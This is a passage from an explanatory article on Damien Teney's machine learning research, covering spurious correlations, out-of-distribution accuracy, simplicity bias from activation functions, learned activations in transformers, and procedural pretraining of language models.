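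Defenders of the usual practice can reply that such cases are rare. Earlier researchers had found a common pattern but had not claimed that it always holds. Teney and colleagues conceded that they could not estimate how often the inverse pattern occurs, and argued only that nobody should assume in advance that it will not occur.

Later work has not settled how often in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy move in opposite directions. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue. OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose when half the training labels were subject to random errors and the models had memorized them. With clean labels, the two rose together. This suggests that a misleading clue alone is often not enough to cause the inverse relationship, although the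 Camelyon17 result needed no added errors.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, questioned the positive pattern between ID and OOD accuracy. They found subsets of standard OOD test sets, sometimes more than half of the images, on which models with higher ID accuracy did worse. Their method searches for such subsets, so it is not very surprising that they found some, but the size of the subsets is surprising. Inverse patterns may well be rare across whole benchmarks but common for particular kinds of images within them.

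### Choosing a training method for the data

Researchers have proposed many training methods for out-of-distribution (OOD) data, and no single one beats standard training in all cases. In *OOD-Chameleon* (2024), Jiang and Teney asked whether a program could learn which method suits a dataset before training any model on it. Liangze Jiang, the first author, was at EPFL and Idiap.

They considered standard training and four methods that give more weight to *groups* that are rare in the data, such as people with an open mouth and no lipstick when most open-mouthed people in the photographs wear lipstick. Oversampling repeats examples from the small groups, and undersampling drops examples from the large ones. GroupDRO focuses training on whichever group currently has the highest error, and logits adjustment requires a larger margin for the small groups.

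To teach a program to choose a method, Jiang and Teney made 720 datasets with known shifts by resampling CelebA, a collection of face photographs with labels for features such as lipstick. The datasets varied in size, in the balance of labels and attributes, and in how strongly the two were correlated. They trained models with all five methods on each dataset and marked a method as suitable if its error on the worst group was within five percentage points of the best. They then trained a small network, the selector, on 80% of the CelebA datasets to predict the suitable methods from a short list of numbers describing each dataset. They tested it on the rest and on MetaShift, a set of indoor and outdoor pictures of cats and dogs.

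On the remaining CelebA tasks, the selector picked a suitable method 75.0% of the time, compared with 28.5% for a random choice. The effect on the error for the worst group was smaller:

| Method used | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training on every task | 57.8% | 47.1% |
| Undersampling on every task | 49.8% | 40.1% |
| The selector's choice | 47.7% | 39.0% |
| The best method for each task | 44.9% | 36.4% |

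Undersampling was the best single method, and the selector improved on it by one or two points. Even a perfect choice among the five methods left a worst-group error of 44.9% on CelebA, not much better than the 50% expected from random guessing. The methods themselves therefore limited performance more than the choice among them did.

A simple decision tree did almost as well as the network, and its rules are readable. It tended to select undersampling for severe shifts with plenty of data, logits adjustment for large shifts with little data, and standard training or oversampling for mild shifts. The main version of the selector needs labels for the suspected shortcut, so someone must identify a possible shortcut in advance. Jiang and Teney also tried estimated labels, with good results, but left tests on naturally occurring shifts to future work.

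### Public statements on reliability

On January 30, 2023, Amazon named Teney among 26 recipients of its research awards, which come with funding and access to its computing services. His project was on underspecification in conversational AI. In Idiap's *Damien Teney receives an Amazon Research Award*, he said that the "seeming omniscience" of some recent models was offset by "a complete lack of reliability". He added that most commercial and industrial uses need reliable or transparent solutions to fairly narrow tasks.

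According to Idiap, the UNDERSPEC-ROBUSTNESS project runs from April 2023 to December 2026. One aim is to complete the measure of underspecification that the 2022 paper left unfinished. Another is to generate ambiguous examples, in which the clues a model could use point to different answers, and ask people which answer is right. Their responses would be another way to supply the information missing from the training data.

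In April 2024, Idiap publicized "Neural Redshift", a paper on why neural networks generalize, in *Understanding neural networks for better collaborations with AI*. Teney said there that if a network finds a cancer in a medical image, most people will expect doctors to know why. He said that people expect a process to be explainable before they trust it, "especially for sensitive domains". Neither announcement includes any views from Teney on AI risk, alignment or regulation.

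Research from 2026 supports part of the 2023 remark. According to *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026), models still commonly rely on misleading clues, including in medical data, and can have high average accuracy while doing unacceptably badly on some groups. Correcting them is also difficult. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), models corrected for shortcuts did much worse in the final test than in validation. Although a few labeled examples can be enough to choose a model, as on Camelyon17, most of the study's datasets had only two examples of each rare group, so a model could get both right by chance and be chosen for it.

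These findings do not show a "complete lack of reliability", since they describe models that work well on average and fail in particular cases. They also provide little evidence about the conversational systems that Teney's project was about. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) examines models closer to those systems, two small open models that answer questions about images. Further training on misleading images made both models better at handling new kinds of misleading clues, but worse on ordinary images.

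## Idiap from 2024: research on inductive bias and on pretraining with abstract data

In his earlier papers on shortcuts, Teney took simplicity bias as given and tried to work around it. From 2024, he and several collaborators studied where the bias comes from and whether a designer can change it.

### Networks with random weights

Many researchers attributed simplicity bias to gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights in small steps during training. This did not explain why networks found without gradient descent could do just as well on new data, or why language models tended to produce simple sequences before any training. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues therefore examined networks with random weights in *Neural Redshift* (2024). These networks have had no training, so any tendency they show must come from their design. The team presented the work in a talk at CVPR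 2024, a large computer vision conference.

They gave each network two inputs between −1 and 1 and recorded its output at every point on a regular grid. Drawn in shades of gray, the outputs form a picture of the function. A simple function looks like a soft blur, and a very complex one looks like static on a television. To put a number on this, they broke the picture down into waves and computed the average frequency:

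$$C(f) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \tilde{f}(k)\,k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \tilde{f}(k)}$$

Here $\tilde{f}(k)$ is the strength of the waves with frequency $k$. If a function has strength 0.8 at frequency 1 and 0.2 at frequency 5, its complexity is 1.8. Swapping the two strengths raises it to 4.2. They also tried a version with polynomials instead of waves, and a third measure based on how far a standard algorithm could compress the outputs, and the measures agreed closely.

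The most important component was the *activation function*, a simple formula that a network applies to each number inside a layer. Without one, any stack of layers would amount to a single linear formula. The standard choice for years was ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Nearly all the random ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of the number of layers or the size of the weights. Doubling the input to ReLU doubles its output, so larger weights mostly stretch the function without adding wiggles. With other activation functions, such as a sine wave, complexity rose steeply as the researchers added layers or enlarged the weights.

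Two other common components favor simplicity. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the activation function. This brought complexity close to the minimum for every activation function tested, at any depth. Layer normalization rescales the numbers in a layer to a fixed average and spread, which cancels the effect of large weights. Multiplying internal values together, as the attention layers in language models do, raised complexity. The number of units per layer made no difference.

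Teney and colleagues concluded that neural networks have no inherent simplicity bias. As a counterexample, they built a network whose weights directly set the strengths of the waves that make up its output. With random weights, all frequencies are equally strong and the output is white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but they found it useless in practice. They suggested that researchers had settled on ReLU and other components partly because these favor simple functions, which suit the simple patterns common in real data.

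The bias remained after training. In one test, the correct label depended on the remainder after dividing a sum of integers by 10, 7 or 4. The smaller the divisor, the more often the label flips as the sum grows. ReLU networks solved only the version with 10. On the other two, they fitted the training data perfectly but failed on new examples. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three when the researchers multiplied the input to the activation function by a suitable constant. The harder versions needed a larger constant, which shifts the network toward complex functions.

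The same constant affected how much networks relied on shortcuts. In another test, both a handwritten digit and a band of color predicted the training label. Networks with a small constant relied on the color. Those with an intermediate constant were best at using the digit, and those with a larger one were worse.

Teney and colleagues took this as evidence that a network does well on new data when the complexity its design favors matches that of the task. The remainder test seems to count against a possible objection, that a network need only find the simplest function that fits because a harder task already rules out the simplest candidates. Whether it does depends on what "simple" means. The rule "take the remainder after dividing by 4" is a very short program, but its output changes rapidly as the sum grows, so it is complex when measured by frequency. Some activation functions also failed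 at any setting of the constant, so complexity is only part of what matters. Most of the experiments used small networks, and they do not rule out a contribution from gradient descent.

### Learning an activation function for a task

If the activation function largely determines the bias, some tasks may need a different one. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, wrote a program to find it. They described an activation function by its height at about 50 points, joined by straight lines, which allows almost any shape. The program then runs two nested loops:

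1. The inner loop gives a network new random weights and trains it with the activation function held fixed.
2. The outer loop measures the error on examples left out of that training and adjusts the heights to reduce it.

The random weights and the left-out examples changed each time so that the function would not become tailored to one network. Finally, the researchers froze the function, trained a new network with it in the usual way, and compared that network with a ReLU network.

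On four standard image classification datasets, the learned functions brought almost no improvement. When the search started from ReLU, it arrived at a function very close to GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that was already widely used. This is probably because researchers had chosen their designs by trial and error, largely on tasks like these.

The exception applies to classification and not to images as such. The researchers also trained networks to output the class as a single number, for example 7 for a picture of a seven, and rounded the result. This is harder, because a 4 and a 9 can look alike but are far apart as numbers. The learned functions now helped on all four datasets, as these accuracies for networks with four hidden layers show:

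| Activation function | Handwritten digits | Clothing | House numbers | Small photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 76.7% | 73.9% | 42.9% | 16.1% |
| Learned on the same dataset | 79.7% | 75.1% | 54.1% | 22.6% |

They also ran tests on 16 tabular datasets, where neural networks often do worse than decision trees. In such data, a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Learned activation functions closed the gap with the trees, and learning a separate function for each column did better still. On modular addition, a network with a learned function reached high test accuracy about ten times faster than one with ReLU.

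To study shortcuts, the researchers returned to the collages, this time combining a digit and a photograph, each from ten classes. The ReLU network used only the digit. With one learned activation function, the network relied more on the photograph, and with another, more on the digit. But to learn each function, they used validation images in which only the desired half predicted the label, so the missing information had to come from outside the training data, as in Teney's earlier work. Even then, the network went back to relying mainly on the digit if training continued long enough.

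The learned functions are also specialized. The one learned on small photographs cut accuracy on handwritten digits from 76.7% to 57.6%. Three of the four functions in the image experiment did worse than ReLU on average across the four datasets. All the experiments used simple networks and ran on a single laptop. The search would require a lot of compute for a large model.

In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) tested larger models from CLIP, a family that matches images with text. They varied the simplicity bias by smoothing the activation function or rescaling the layer normalization. The best level of bias differed even among image classification tasks. Models with a stronger bias had better OOD accuracy, while those with a weaker bias were more resistant to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to cause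 an error. The claim that the usual bias suits image classification is therefore too broad, since the 2025 result behind it concerns ordinary accuracy on small pictures.

Whether a preference for simple patterns helps or hurts probably depends on the misleading clue. It hurts if the clue is simpler than the real task, such as color when the task is to recognize digits, and can help if the clue is a fine detail. This may explain why the OOD result seems at odds with Teney's earlier work on shortcuts, where simplicity bias caused the problem.

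Chang and colleagues also found a problem with the complexity measure that Teney and colleagues used in 2025, which adds up how much a model's output rises and falls along a straight path between two training examples. As Chang and colleagues smoothed the activation function of one CLIP model, this measure barely changed, going from 0.31 to 0.32 and back. Their own measure, which compares sensitivity to coarse and fine image detail, rose from 1.59 to 2.42.

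### Adelaide again, and transformers

Teney returned to AIML for a Swiss-funded visit from December 2024 to March 2025. Several of his later papers have co-authors there, including Hemanth Saratchandran, Zachary Shinnick and van den Hengel.

With Jiang, Saratchandran and Simon Lucey, Teney applied the search for activation functions to transformers, the design behind most language models. A transformer processes a sequence of *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or other symbols. Its attention layers determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, and its other main layers, called MLPs, process each position separately. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, replaced the fixed formulas in both. In standard attention, the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is proportional to the expression on the left, where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are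 vectors computed from the two positions and $d$ is their length. They replaced it with the one on the right, where $\phi$ is a learned function:

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right) \;\longrightarrow\; \phi(q_i)\cdot\phi(k_j)$$

They used eight small algorithmic tasks, such as adding four-digit numbers. Transformers with learned functions often learned much faster, two to three times as fast on addition. Most of the benefit disappeared on other tasks, where many of these transformers did worse than a standard one. In 2025, functions learned on one algorithmic task had often helped on others, but those tasks were much more alike, each combining two inputs by a single rule.

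One task was to copy a sequence. A standard transformer trained on sequences of up to 10 tokens failed completely on longer ones. The researchers started from a variant that does slightly better, trained its weights on up to 10 tokens, and adjusted the learned functions on up to 15. This also improved accuracy on longer sequences, but did not solve the problem.

On English text and computer code, the gains were small but carried over better between datasets. The learned functions also run more slowly than the standard ones, so Teney and colleagues do not recommend them for practical use. They see the gains as evidence that the standard transformer is not the best possible design even for language, and is further from the best for arithmetic.

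### Pretraining on abstract data

A designer can also change a network's inductive bias by choosing the data it is trained on first. Language models normally start from random weights and learn to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage called *pretraining*. Procedural pretraining adds a short phase before the text, in which the model trains on procedural data: sequences that a simple algorithm generates and that contain no natural language.

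One kind of procedural data simulates a stack, a memory that works like a pile of plates. "Push" puts a symbol on top, and "pop" removes the top one. In the training sequence "push A, push B, pop, push C", for example, the pop removes B, so A and C remain. The model must predict these final contents. The symbols have no meaning, so the model can succeed only by tracking how each operation changes the stack.

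Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, first tested very small transformers. In one task, the model saw 30 pairs of symbols and had to recall the partner of one symbol. Accuracy was 11% when training started from random weights and 98% after pretraining on sequences of correctly nested brackets. Shuffling the sequences removed the benefit, so the order of the symbols mattered. Each kind of procedural data helped with some skills and harmed others. The bracket data, for example, reduced accuracy at sorting numbers from 83% to 56%.

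They then trained larger models on web text, computer code and mathematics problems. Adding 2.1 million procedural tokens, or 0.1–0.3% of the amount of ordinary data, improved the results on all three. The researchers also measured how much ordinary data a model needed after procedural pretraining to match the loss, or prediction error, of one trained on the full amount:

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary data | Full amount (tokens) | Procedural tokens | Share of ordinary data needed |
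|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 124 million | Web text | 655 million | 2.1 million | 55% |
| About 124 million | Code | 1 billion | 2.1 million | 67% |
| About 124 million | Mathematics | 1.6 billion | 10.4 million | 86% |
| 1.3 billion | Web text | 6.6 billion | 82 million | 66% |
| 1.3 billion | Code | 10.5 billion | 82 million | 75% |

The 55, 67 and 86% figures in the abstract come from the small models, although they appear just after a mention of models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. In the largest models, the saving was still 34% of the web text, compared with 45% in the small ones, even though procedural data made up a larger share of the total. Two model sizes are too few to show whether the saving would keep shrinking as models grow, particularly because the amount of training data also changed.

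To find out where the benefit lies, Jiang and colleagues kept only some of the layers from the procedural phase and reset the others to random weights. Keeping the attention layers worked best for pure code. For English, keeping the MLP layers worked better, and the small model then needed only 42% of the web text. This is surprising because researchers believe that MLP layers store facts, and procedural data contain none. In the tests with very small transformers, shuffling the weights within each layer removed most of the benefit, so the benefit does not come merely from a better overall scale of the weights.

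In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (September 2026), Shinnick, Saratchandran, Teney and van den Hengel examined what models learn from the stack data. They trained models of 135 and 360 million parameters on stack sequences, then on educational web text, and finally on questions that take several steps to answer. To say where a film's director was born, for example, a model must first work out who the director was.

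The largest gain was the smaller model's 3.9 points on MuSiQue, a dataset of such questions. The score, called F1, measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 100. The models were no better at predicting ordinary text, and the larger one was slightly worse. The gains were concentrated in questions where each step depends on the previous one, with no consistent gain on questions that compare separate facts, such as which of two people was born first.

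For comparison, the researchers used a queue, in which a pop removes the oldest symbol instead of the newest, so the same four operations leave B and C. Models trained on the queue did worse on the questions than models trained without procedural data. Shinnick and colleagues do not explain why, but one possible reason is that the queue task has an easier solution. The symbols left in a queue are always the most recent ones, so a model can count the pops and copy the end of the list. With a stack, it has to match each pop to the push it cancels.

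The gain also depended on timing. It was largest when the stack data came before the web text, smaller when they came partway through it, and absent on average when they came after it. This suggests that the stack data change how the model learns from text. The early advantage lasted through the 2.7 billion tokens of text that the smaller model was trained on.

These models are far smaller than leading language models, and Jiang and colleagues note that theirs were also trained on less text relative to their size. Shinnick and colleagues point to separate work in which the benefits of abstract data persisted through much longer training, with about 400 tokens per parameter compared with 20 in their own. It is still unknown whether the benefits would persist in a model many times larger.

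As of late 2026, Teney still heads the machine learning group at Idiap. The transformer paper also lists him at Adelaide University, the successor to the University of Adelaide, but the September paper lists only Idiap.
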